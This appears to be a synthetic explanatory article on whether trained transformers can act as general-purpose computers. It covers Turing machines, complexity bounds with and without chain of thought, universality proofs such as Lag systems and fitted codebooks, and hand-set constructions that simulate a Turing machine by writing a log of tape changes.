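# General-purpose computation in trained transformers, and whether reasoning uses it

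## Turing machines, transformers and the three questions

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, and today's large language models use this design. What a transformer does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. With suitable weights and room to write down intermediate steps, a transformer can run any program that an ordinary computer can run. This is a mathematical result about weights that someone could choose, and it doesn't show whether training produces such weights or whether a language model uses this ability when it works through a problem in writing. Someone who claims that a model "contains a computer" may mean any of these things, and judging the claim requires some understanding of what a general computer is and which parts of a transformer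 could act as one.

### Turing machines and automata

The standard definition of a general computer starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary device modelled on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Turing (1936) described it in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol or a blank, and a head that scans one cell at a time. It also has a state, taken from a finite list, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of state and scanned symbol, and specifies the symbol to write, the direction to move the head by one cell, and the next state. The machine applies rules until it enters a halting state, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. A machine may never halt on some inputs.

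A very small example comes from Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026), in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, who call it INVERT. It flips every bit from the head's starting position rightward. With A for the working state, H for the halting state and an underscore for a blank cell, the whole machine is:

- In state A, scanning 0: write 1, move right, stay in A.
- In state A, scanning 1: write 0, move right, stay in A.
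- In state A, scanning a blank: leave it blank, move right, go to H.

Here is a run on the input 11001100, with the state written just to the left of the scanned cell:

```
start     A 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 _
step 1    0 A 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 _
step 2    0 0 A 0 0 1 1 0 0 _
step 3    0 0 1 A 0 1 1 0 0 _
 ...
step 8    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 A _
step 9    0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 _ H
```

The machine starts in state A over a 1, so it follows the rule for 1, writing 0 and moving right. It follows the same rule at step 2, switches to the rule for 0 at step 3, and halts when it reads a blank at step 9.

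INVERT's head never returns to anything it has written, so the machine uses its tape for input and output but not as memory. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, give a machine whose head does go back. It decides whether the length of a row of 1s is a power of two. The head sweeps along the row crossing off every second remaining 1, returns to the left end and sweeps again. Eight 1s become four, then two, then one, and the machine accepts. Six become three, an odd number greater than one, and it rejects. Seven states are enough for a row of any length because the crosses on the tape record the machine's progress.

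A finite-state automaton lacks that resource, since it has a fixed number of states and no tape. It reads its input one symbol at a time, from left to right, and updates its state at each symbol. Two states are enough to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, a task known as parity. No finite-state automaton can recognize powers of two for rows of every length, because its only memory is its current state and the number of states does not grow with the row. But an automaton that may also print a symbol at each step can run INVERT, so a language model does not need to be a general computer to run INVERT perfectly.

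All of these machines do one job each. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, a single fixed machine that does the job of any other when it receives that other machine's description as input. If U is the universal machine, M any Turing machine and x an input for M, then U(M; x) = M(x). The description has to be a string of symbols, and Turing's own code writes a state as D followed by some number of A's and a symbol as D followed by some number of C's. In that code, with the states A and H as DA and DAA, and with blank, 0 and 1 as D, DC and DCC, the three rules of INVERT become:

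```
DADCDCCRDA;DADCCDCRDA;DADDRDAA
```

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the universal machine keeps such a string in one region of its tape and writes M's successive configurations in another. A configuration consists of the contents of M's tape, the head's position and the state. At each step, the universal machine compares M's current state and symbol with one rule after another until it finds a match, then copies out the configuration with that rule's change made. This involves searching, comparing, copying and erasing. Because the program is stored on the tape as letters, just as the data are, one fixed table of rules can run programs that its designer never saw. Programmers call such software an interpreter.

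A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. No physical device has unlimited memory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more than all the atoms in the universe could supply. A laptop counts as Turing-complete in the sense that it would need only more memory, and the same standard should apply to a transformer.

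### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. This vector had 512 entries in the original transformer of 2017 and can have tens of thousands in large models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the usual number of layers as 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer.

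Attention carries information from one position to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the vector at "it" needs something from the vector at "chicken". To get it, the network computes three further vectors at each position by multiplying the position's vector by learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The score between the current position and an earlier one is the dot product of the current query with the earlier key, divided by a constant. The network turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

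$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the condition $j\le i$ means that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The operation resembles a table lookup, except that a query can partly match several entries and retrieve a mixture of them. Each layer runs several of these lookups, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

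How much attention mixes information from different positions depends on the function that turns scores into weights. Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. In an example from Chiang and colleagues, three positions with scores of 0, 1 and 1 get softmax weights of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42. Theorists often replace softmax with hardmax, or hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest score. When two positions tie for highest, as in this example, one version of hardmax splits the weight equally between them, and another gives all of it to the rightmost. Enlarging the scores brings softmax as close to hardmax as one likes. With scores of 0, 10 and 10, softmax gives the first position a weight of about 0.00002. A weight that small is harmless in ordinary text but could matter a good deal in a computation thousands of steps long.

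The feed-forward layer is a small two-step network that takes in the vector at one position and adds its result to that vector. It has no access to other positions, and within a layer it uses the same weights at every position. This makes it well suited to storing something like a rule table. If attention has already brought the current state and the scanned symbol into one vector, a feed-forward layer can map the pair to the next state, the symbol to write and the move.

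After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. The computation from input to predicted token is called a forward pass. The designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so a long division gets as many layers as "2 + 2", and some problems can't be solved in a single pass.

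### Writing as memory

To produce more than one token, the software appends each chosen token to the text and runs the network again. Attention can still use the vectors computed at earlier positions, but a computation that needs more layers than one pass provides must return its intermediate result to the first layer as a written token. The text thus serves as working memory, and the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

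A model's chain of thought is the sequence of tokens it writes and then reads back before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* recounts that in 2022 Google researchers found that asking language models for step-by-step solutions let them solve problems that had seemed beyond them. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked.

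When a model runs INVERT this way, the prompt holds the three rules and the starting tape. The model writes out the tape as it stands after one step, and in later passes it reads that line and writes the next. In one version of Lima and colleagues' experiment, each request to the model contained only the instructions, the rules and the latest tape, so the simulated machine's state passed from one step to the next only through the text.

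Unlike a Turing machine, which can overwrite cells on its tape, a model can only add to the end of its chain of thought. A model that writes only the changes to the tape must therefore recover a cell's current content by using attention to find the latest step that wrote to it. The text is also finite in practice, since every model has a maximum input length.

### Circuits

Even if a transformer has parts suited to the job, researchers still have to find those parts in use in a trained network. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this search to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The paper separates two circuits in each attention head. One runs through the queries and keys and determines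 which positions the head attends to, and the other runs through the values and determines what the head passes on from those positions.

Elhage and colleagues studied very small models, with at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In the two-layer models they found what they call induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. An induction head depends on a head in the layer below, which is why none appeared in one-layer models. Training on text produced this algorithm without anyone designing it, so training can find procedures as well as memorized associations, though copying is far simpler than running arbitrary programs. They also reported much less success in understanding feed-forward layers, which makes it harder to look for a Turing machine in a transformer, since its rule table might well be stored there.

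In complexity theory, a "circuit" is instead a network of logic gates, and a "circuit class" such as TC0 is the set of problems that gate networks of a certain shape can solve.

### Three questions

With these terms in hand, the claim that a model contains a computer splits into three questions.

Do some weights make a transformer a general computer? Researchers approach this question by treating the network as a programmable device and setting its weights freely, without regard to training. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved in 2019 that the answer is yes for an idealized transformer with hard attention that feeds its output back in as input. In the version Chiang and colleagues teach, the theorem gives a separate transformer for each Turing machine. This includes the universal Turing machine, whose transformer can run any program described in its prompt without changing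 its weights.

Does training find such weights? Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly to make the model's predictions fit its data better. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that this process will reach them. In their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues call the two subjects expressivity and trainability, and describe a case in which the answers differ. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that solves parity, a task that a two-state automaton can do. But when Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues tried to train transformers on parity, the networks failed to learn it even for strings of 2 to 50 symbols. Training can therefore fail on a task even when a transformer that solves it exists. Both results concern transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps, so they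 do not settle what training finds when a model can write them.

Does a model use such weights when it reasons? A model might be able to run any small Turing machine on request and still solve an algebra problem by recalling similar problems. Its written steps might then resemble a calculation but contribute little to the answer. Conversely, a model with no general machine inside it might reason well using many special-purpose procedures. Theory shows that a model can in principle reuse its intermediate results, but not that it does. Evidence has to come from the reasoning itself, for instance from altering a written step and checking whether the answer changes, or from tracing the circuits active while the model works.

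The answers to the three questions help predict when a model will fail. A model that executes general procedures should handle new programs and longer runs until errors or memory limits stop it, whereas one that relies on narrower tricks may fail as soon as a problem falls outside the range of its training. The answers also determine where to look for an explanation of the model's output. If the model does its computation through the written steps, reading them is a way to follow how it reached its answer. Otherwise, the explanation has to come from inside the network.

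## What to count as a general computer inside a transformer

Some computations need more layers than one forward pass provides, so a general computer inside a transformer has to consist of the network and the loop that feeds its output back in. Complexity theory describes more exactly what each pass and the loop contribute.

### One pass, and many passes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a single pass can solve only problems in the class TC0 if the precision of the numbers inside the network is logarithmic in the input length. For a million tokens, that means a small multiple of 20 bits, since 20 bits are enough to write down any position in the text. Real models use a fixed precision, often 16 or 32 bits.

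TC0 is a class of problems that shallow networks of threshold gates can solve. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number. On the input 110011, the gate for "at most three 1s" outputs 0 because there are four. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved with one circuit for each input length, where the depth (the longest path from an input to the output) stays constant as inputs grow and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial. Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s is odd, can be solved at any input length with three layers. For every odd number k, the first layer tests whether the input has at least k 1s and whether it has at most k. The second layer checks whether both tests succeeded for the same k, and the third outputs 1 if that happened for any k. Merrill and Sabharwal also require the circuits to be uniform,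 meaning that one Turing machine with very little memory can write out the circuit for each length. Without that condition, the circuits for different lengths could be unrelated, and a family of them could solve problems that no algorithm can.

Transformers fall under this bound because they process all positions at once, with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the text's length. The same parallelism makes them fast to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a polynomial number of steps, one pass can't solve systems of linear equations in general, or decide whether a given grammar generates a given string. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it. The bound is asymptotic, so it doesn't rule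 out a large model solving small systems of equations in one pass. Researchers still use the bound to derive limits. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that proving a problem lies outside uniform TC0 would immediately show that such a transformer can't solve it.

The bound no longer applies once the model reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a model gains from a given number of written steps:

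| Written steps on an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which a Turing machine can solve with about log n cells of working memory |
| About n | Everything a finite-state automaton can do, and nothing that needs memory more than proportional to n |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds little, if anything, and the two researchers found no concrete problem where it would help. A linear number lets the model imitate any finite-state automaton, which a single pass can't do in general unless two complexity classes turn out to be equal. A quadratic number lets it decide whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links. These gains follow from a construction in which the transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine by writing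 t tokens. The construction assumes hard attention that splits its weight equally among ties, positions that attend only to strictly earlier positions, and a slightly generalized form of layer normalization, the operation that rescales vectors between layers. Its precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. The upper limits in the table hold without the special architecture.

If nothing limits the number of steps, the construction can simulate any Turing machine for as long as it runs. Each token requires one pass through the whole network, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that even a polynomial number of passes will often be impractical for a large model.

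### One network for every program

The construction produces different weights for each Turing machine, and only a network built for a universal machine takes its program as input.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, built a network of this kind directly, without starting from a universal Turing machine. In symbols, their theorem is

$$\exists\,\Gamma\;\;\forall\varphi\;\;\exists\,\pi_\varphi\;\;\forall x:\quad \text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi\cdot\text{tokenize}(x))\big)=\varphi(x)$$

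There is one transformer Γ such that, for every computable function φ, some prompt π makes Γ compute φ(x) for every input x. The prompt can depend on φ but not on x, and the transformer can depend on neither.

The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. Its instructions move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction if the scanned cell holds a 0 or if it holds a 1, and halt. To tell a 0 from a blank, the tape stores each symbol in two cells, with 10 for 0, 11 for 1 and 00 for a blank. INVERT then takes nine instructions:

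```
0   A!8   if the cell holds 0 (a blank symbol), go to 8
1   AR    move right, to the cell with the bit
2   A?5   if the bit is 1, go to 5
3   A1    write 1
4   A?6   go to 6 (the cell now always holds 1)
5   A0    write 0
6   AR    move right, to the next symbol
7   A?1   if the cell holds 1 (not a blank), go to 1
8   #     halt
```

Qiu and colleagues also explain why no trick could satisfy the theorem. The transformer can't have memorized every computable function, because it is finite and there are infinitely many such functions. The prompt can't list the answers for every input, because it is also finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. Tokenize and readout, which convert the inputs and outputs, can't do the computing, because they take time proportional to the length of what they convert and many functions take far longer to compute. In practice, it is hardest to rule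 out that the conversion does the computing.

### Finite memory

A real model has a fixed maximum input length and fixed numerical precision. With nothing else attached, it has only finitely many possible configurations, so it is a very large finite-state automaton. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that most proofs of Turing-completeness let the precision or the context window (the stretch of text the model can take in at once) grow with the input. Such proofs concern a family of ever larger transformers, just as a circuit family has a new circuit for each input length. Cui and colleagues argue that the proofs therefore establish nothing about whether a single deployed model is Turing-complete.

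A laptop is a finite-state automaton in the same strict sense, and it still counts as Turing-complete because it would need only more memory. A fair question for a transformer is therefore what would have to change to let it tackle a longer problem. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that the window is enough. For any Turing machine, including a universal one, there is a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision that simulates it on inputs of every length, if the window is long enough. Only the encoding of positions has to change, according to an explicit formula. They also proved that a window of length s gives such transformers the power of a Turing machine with about s cells of tape:

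$$\mathsf{WINDOW}[s(n)]=\mathsf{SPACE}[s(n)]$$

The window thus has to be as long as the machine's tape, but not as long as the record of its whole run. Its tokens form a queue that holds the tape, and the oldest token drops out when the model writes a new one. The original construction writes about s tokens for each step of the Turing machine. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to s raised to a power arbitrarily close to zero, by using more attention heads or layers. By Cui and colleagues' definition, these transformers still form a family, since each window length makes a different system, but they differ roughly as a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory differs from one with 32.

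Cui and colleagues make a stronger point about the software around the model, which they call the context manager. When a text outgrows the window, this program chooses which tokens the model receives next. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex CLI can replace earlier text with a summary. In a simple version of this, the system has a constant amount of working memory, however long it runs. If the manager instead slides the window along a stored string and appends each new token at the end, the system can use memory proportional to the input. If the manager can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete even if the transformer is useless. Outside software can therefore reasonably store the text and pass it back, as a laptop's memory does, but the network itself has to apply the program's rules.

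### A universal machine from untrained weights

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, present a case that meets this condition but still seems to prove too much. They show that a trained language model is a universal computer, and that networks with random weights are too. They conclude that training improves a model's "programmability", the ease of finding an input that makes the model do what one wants, rather than giving it its computing power.

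Their proofs use a Lag system, a type of machine that Hao Wang described in 1963, which has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it finds the rule for the first two symbols of the string, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. A language model can carry out these steps if the software shows it two symbols, appends its reply to the end of the string, and moves along by one symbol. In ordinary text generation, a model instead continues from the end of what it has just read.

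The string acts as a ring, since whatever leaves the front can rejoin at the back. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, worked out how to run a Turing machine on such a ring. Each symbol is a triple made of the content of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is there, and a marker that helps to move the head. Moving a marker to the left takes three kinds of rule. If neither of the first two symbols has the marker, the first goes to the back unchanged. If the second has it, the first goes to the back with the marker added. If the first has it, the first goes to the back without it. Here is one move, with an asterisk as the marker:

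```
a  b  c* d
b  c* d  a
c* d  a  b*
d  a  b* c
```

The marker has moved from c to its left-hand neighbour, b. Moving to the right is much harder, because no rule can pass a marker from a symbol to the one behind it. The solution is to send a fast signal around the ring repeatedly, pushing a slow one along until the slow one reaches the right-hand neighbour. On a ring of n symbols, one leftward step of the Turing machine takes 2n applications of the rules, and an ordinary rightward step takes n(n−1)² + 3n. With 100 symbols, that is 200 calls to the language model for a step to the left and 980,400 for a step to the right. The proof shows only that this kind of computation is possible, and the method is too slow for practical use.

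To get a universal system, the researchers started from a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, which Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009. The 2024 translation had 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and the 2026 version has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. In the newer version, 14 rules append two symbols and the rest append one. Without those 14, the string could never grow, and the system would have no more memory than its input took up.

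For the trained model, Lewandowski and colleagues used Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, whose weights Meta has released. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens and put the rule list in a system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every request. An automated search revised the prompt, using the rules the model still got wrong, until the model gave the correct output for all 1,857 rules. They removed randomness from the model's choice of tokens, so the same request always gets the same reply. Every step of every computation applies one of these rules, so checking this finite list proves that the model can run any program on any input. The team had done the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google later deprecated that model, and outsiders could no longer check the result.

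This is a valid proof, but it requires little of Llama. In each call, the model finds a pair of symbols in a list and copies out the entry beside it. Schuurmans and colleagues themselves proved that a 4-gram model, which is a table listing which word follows each run of three, can simulate any Turing machine under the same procedure. This makes sense because the rules of a Turing machine are also a small table, and most of the machine's power comes from applying them repeatedly to a large memory. Universality by itself is therefore a weak property, which a system can have without doing anything people would recognize as reasoning. The interpreter was also in the prompt, and Llama's weights supplied the ability to follow a written list of rules without a mistake.

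Lewandowski and colleagues used no prompt with the untrained networks. They froze each network's random weights and trained a codebook, which turns each of the 249 symbols into an input vector and turns the network's output vector back into the symbol with the nearest code. Each training update used all 1,857 rules. They tested an attention network, a recurrent network (which processes symbols one at a time and keeps a running state) and a network that adjusts some of its own weights as it processes symbols. They ran each type from 30 random initializations, with vectors of 64 numbers, and every run ended with a codebook that made the frozen network apply every rule correctly. Some runs needed only about 1,000 updates.

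### Where the rules come from

The codebook can't apply the rules on its own, because it encodes each symbol separately and a rule's output depends on two adjacent symbols. The frozen network must combine the two symbols' vectors, and Lewandowski and colleagues have shown that random weights are enough to do this.

The random weights contain no information about the rules of Neary and Woods's machine. Picking one symbol out of 249 takes log₂ 249, or about 7.96 bits, so listing an output for each of 1,857 rules takes roughly 15,000 bits. The list has a shorter description, because an algorithm generates it from a table of only 30 entries, but the random weights didn't contain that description either. The information can only have come from fitting the codebook, the one thing that training changed. The codebook is large enough to hold it, with 249 vectors of 64 numbers each, or 15,936 numbers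 in all. The experiment therefore trains the codebook at the network's edge instead of the weights inside the network. In an ordinary language model, the table that turns tokens into vectors is part of the trained weights, so a network with a fitted codebook isn't an untrained language model.

Philosophers have long debated a similar case, the waterfall argument, which claims that a waterfall plays chess because one can always draw up a scheme that matches states of the water with positions on the board. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, answers that any procedure for translating chess problems into facts about a waterfall would almost certainly solve the chess problems itself and make no real use of the water. The codebook is better than such a procedure because it is finite and, once fitted, works for every program and for runs of any length,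 without redoing the work each time. But the frozen network is nearly as replaceable as the waterfall. Three very different architectures worked equally well, since the codebook only needs something that mixes two vectors in a sufficiently complicated way.

So the conclusion that training adds only programmability is correct if "computing power" means what a system can do under some encoding, however contrived. Lookup tables have that kind of power too. Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that language models don't fail at planning or mathematics for lack of computing power, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour. But the prompt their proof guarantees is a program for a 15-state machine, written in an artificial alphabet and run by a special loop that takes an enormous amount of computation. Its existence doesn't explain why a model gets an algebra problem wrong when someone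 asks in English. What they call programmability covers most of what one would want to know about a trained model, including which descriptions of a task it can act on and whether it can follow rules that are new to it. Llama and the random networks differ greatly in this, since a user can give Llama a new rule by editing one line of a system prompt, whereas giving a random network a new rule would generally mean fitting the codebook again.

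Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, prove a related result and are more explicit about where the program is. They freeze a transformer's internal weights and vary only the embedding, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. For any target transformer with the same numbers of layers and heads, some embedding makes the frozen network reproduce the target's output exactly on every input. The frozen weights can be a sparse pattern of 0s and 1s, or they can be random, in which case the result holds with probability 1. In the sparse construction, the embedding stores the target's weights and the frozen matrices route them to the right places. Liu and colleagues compare the embedding to the program on a universal Turing machine's tape and suggest that much of a transformer's expressive power may lie in how it represents its input. Their networks are universal only in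 that they can reproduce other transformers of a given size, and the theorem does not cover ordinary layer normalization.

For H heads and L layers, the embedding vectors need a length on the order of Hᴸ times the target's width. In one experiment with two heads and three layers, each vector had 1,024 numbers. With 12 heads and 12 layers, the factor would be about nine trillion. The theorem also doesn't establish whether training can find the right embedding. Liu and colleagues trained only the input and output matrices on a task that requires an induction head's lookup one to four times in a row. Random networks with only attention scored 29 to 35 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. After they added layer normalization and residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it, the scores rose to between 86 and 96 percent.

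### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests for a claim that a trained model contains a general computer. A claim that the model can run programs needs to pass only tests 1 to 3. A claim about the network's inner workings also needs to pass test 4, and a claim about how the model reasons needs to pass test 5.

1. Fixed weights run programs given as input. The same weights must run many different programs, each described in the prompt. A model that needs new training for each program fails. The surrounding software may store the text and return it to the model, but it may not apply the rules.

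2. The encoding does not do the work. The scheme that turns programs and data into tokens or vectors should be simple, and nobody should be able to reconstruct the interpreter's rules from it. The fitted codebook fails here. Llama's system prompt passes only if one counts it openly as a program, and then the model gets credit for following rules and not for containing a universal machine. A useful control is to repeat the whole procedure with random weights. If it works equally well, the result reveals nothing about what training put into the network.

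3. Unseen programs and longer runs succeed. New inputs to a familiar program aren't enough, because a model may have learned how that program usually behaves. The test needs rule tables that the model can't have met before, and runs longer than those in its training. Where a machine has few enough rules, researchers can check every one, as Lewandowski and colleagues did, and get a guarantee instead of a sample. In most other cases the outcome will be an error rate per step.

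4. Researchers have located the mechanism and confirmed it causally. They should be able to say which components hold the machine's state, which fetch the scanned symbol and which apply the rule. They should then be able to intervene with predictable results. One method is activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run into another to see whether it changes the output. If a model is running INVERT and someone replaces its internal value for the working state with the value for the halting state, it should stop.

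Contrived encodings are a danger here too, because researchers need a map between the network's vectors and the machine's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any network matches any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, for a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The models couldn't do the task, yet when the researchers swapped internal values between runs, the output changed as the algorithm predicted in 100 percent of cases. As the language models were trained, simpler maps were enough. Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem but may miss variables that a network stores in some other way. That risk seems modest for language models. According to *How Causal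 Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks do have them.

5. The model uses the mechanism on problems that nobody has posed as program execution. Suppose that someone asks for a train connection or the solution to an equation, with no rule table in the prompt. If the components from test 4 are active, and disabling them spoils the answer, then the model is reasoning with its general machine.

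## How hand-set weights simulate a Turing machine

A transformer can't overwrite what it has written, so designers usually have it simulate a Turing machine by writing a log of changes. Each step of the machine becomes one token, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the move of its head. The log never shows the full tape, so the network has to reconstruct the part it needs. In a single forward pass, it works out where the head is, finds the last token that records a write to that cell, reads the symbol, and applies the rule table.

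### A run written as tokens

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) illustrates the format with a one-tape machine that replaces ab with cb, run on the input aab. In the rules below, which carry out this replacement, q0 is the starting state, q1 means the machine has just passed an a, and q2 means it has stepped back to change that a to c.

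| State | Scanning a | Scanning b | Scanning a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | write a, right, q1 | write b, right, q0 | halt |
| q1 | write a, right, q1 | write b, left, q2 | halt |
| q2 | write c, right, q0 | never happens | never happens |

The head starts on the first a, in cell 0, and the run takes six steps. In the full text, shown here, the labels on the left stand in for the marker tokens that separate the parts:

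```
input     a  a  b
step 1    (q1, a, R)
step 2    (q1, a, R)
head      0 1
step 3    (q2, b, L)
step 4    (q0, c, R)
head      0 1
step 5    (q0, b, R)
step 6    (halt, _, S)
output    a  c  b
```

R and L move the head right and left, and S leaves it in place. Each "head" line gives the head's position in binary, lowest digit first, so 0 1 is cell 2. The network writes one of these lines after every r steps, where r is the number of binary digits it uses for positions, here two.

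To write each token, attention has to fetch the following:

| To write | State | Head at | Earlier writes to that cell | Symbol fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | q0 | cell 0 | input a | a |
| step 2 | q1 | cell 1 | input a | a |
| step 3 | q1 | cell 2 | input b | b |
| step 4 | q2 | cell 1 | input a, step 2 a | a, from step 2 |
| step 5 | q0 | cell 2 | input b, step 3 b | b, from step 3 |
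| step 6 | q0 | cell 3 | none | blank |
| second output letter | – | cell 1 | input a, step 2 a, step 4 c | c, from step 4 |

The state is easy to find because the latest step's token contains it. A lookup mistake would show in the last row, where the network copies out the finished tape using the same lookup as during the run. Three tokens have written to cell 1. If attention fetched the symbol from step 2, the output would be aab, as if the machine had changed nothing. If it divided its weight between steps 2 and 4, the result would be a mixture of a and c that represents neither symbol.

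### Why the latest write is hard to find

A query for cell 1 matches every token that ever wrote to cell 1, but only the latest holds the cell's current contents. A single attention score must therefore rank every matching token above every token that doesn't match, however recent, and rank later matches above earlier ones.

The first proof, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019), does this with hard attention and exact fractions. Chiang and colleagues present a version for networks built like today's language models. It finds the head by adding up its moves so far. Attention computes averages, so with equal weight on every token it returns the sum of the moves divided by the number of tokens. Before step 4 the moves are +1, +1 and −1, so the head is at cell 1, and in a text of eight tokens attention returns 1/8. A second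 lookup undoes the division. If the head is at cell h and the text has n tokens, this lookup gives token number j the score (2hj − j²)/n, which is highest at j = h. With h = 1 and n = 8, tokens 0, 1 and 2 score 0, 1/8 and 0.

The tape lookup uses the same trick. Write $g_j$ for the cell that token j wrote to:

$$\text{score}_j = 2hg_j - g_j^2 + \frac{j}{2n}$$

The first two terms add up to h² if the cells match and to at most h² − 1 if they don't. The last term increases with recency but never exceeds 1/2, so it can only break ties between matches.

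We can apply this to the example by leaving out the head lines and numbering the tokens from 0, with a marker token on each side of the input. The input letters are tokens 1 to 3, and the six steps are tokens 5 to 10. When the network has to find the second output letter, the text has 13 tokens. If input letters count as writes, tokens 2, 6 and 8 match cell 1, with scores of 1.08, 1.23 and 1.31. No other token reaches 0.5. Token 8, the step that wrote the c, has the highest score, by 0.08.

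In a text of a million tokens, the two highest attention scores can differ by as little as one millionth. Hard attention still picks the higher one, provided that the network stores the numbers precisely enough to tell them apart. The number of digits this requires grows with the logarithm of the running time. Pérez and his colleagues' query contains the fraction 1/(3(i+1)²), which is about one three-millionth at the thousandth token. Softmax would give two tokens whose scores differ by a millionth practically equal weight. A designer could multiply the scores by a large factor to compensate, but the factor would have to keep growing with the length of the text.

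Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which they used to prove what a transformer gains from written steps, has the same weakness. It represents cell i by a vector of length 1 in the direction of (i, 1, −i, −1). The dot product of two such vectors is largest when the cells are equal, but the directions get closer together as i grows. Brösamle and Eckstein calculated where rounding makes the comparison fail. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, a query for cell 7 finds cell 6 instead. The same error occurs at cell 61 with 32-bit numbers and at cell 7,875 with 64-bit numbers. A construction that needs only logarithmic precision in theory can therefore fail very early on real hardware.

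Something in the network has to grow with the text, according to Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They study a single fixed softmax transformer with the rotary position encoding common in today's models. At finite precision, it can't even add up 1 + 1 + … + 1 correctly for every number of terms, because the rounded position codes eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In a network with L layers, changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens changes the final scores by at most

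$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where C depends only on the network. The attention scores in a fixed network stay within a fixed range, so each token's share of the attention shrinks roughly as 1/n. The difference between an a and a c far back in the log therefore fades, and the network can't keep any fixed margin of confidence in its answers. For this reason most constructions produce a different transformer for each bound on the length, and they differ mainly in which part they enlarge.

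### A search that works in low precision

Brösamle and Eckstein enlarge the network and leave the precision almost unchanged. They write every position in binary, with −1 for the digit 0 and 1 for the digit 1. The dot product of two r-digit codes is r if the codes are equal and at most r − 2 if they aren't, however large the positions are. The vectors passed between layers contain only −1, 0 and 1. Longer runs need more digits, which require wider vectors and more layers.

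To avoid the fractions that averaging the moves would reintroduce, the network writes out the head's position every r steps. At each step's token, it then adds that step's move to the position from the previous token. Each layer carries the position forward by one token, so r + 1 layers carry it from one written position to the next.

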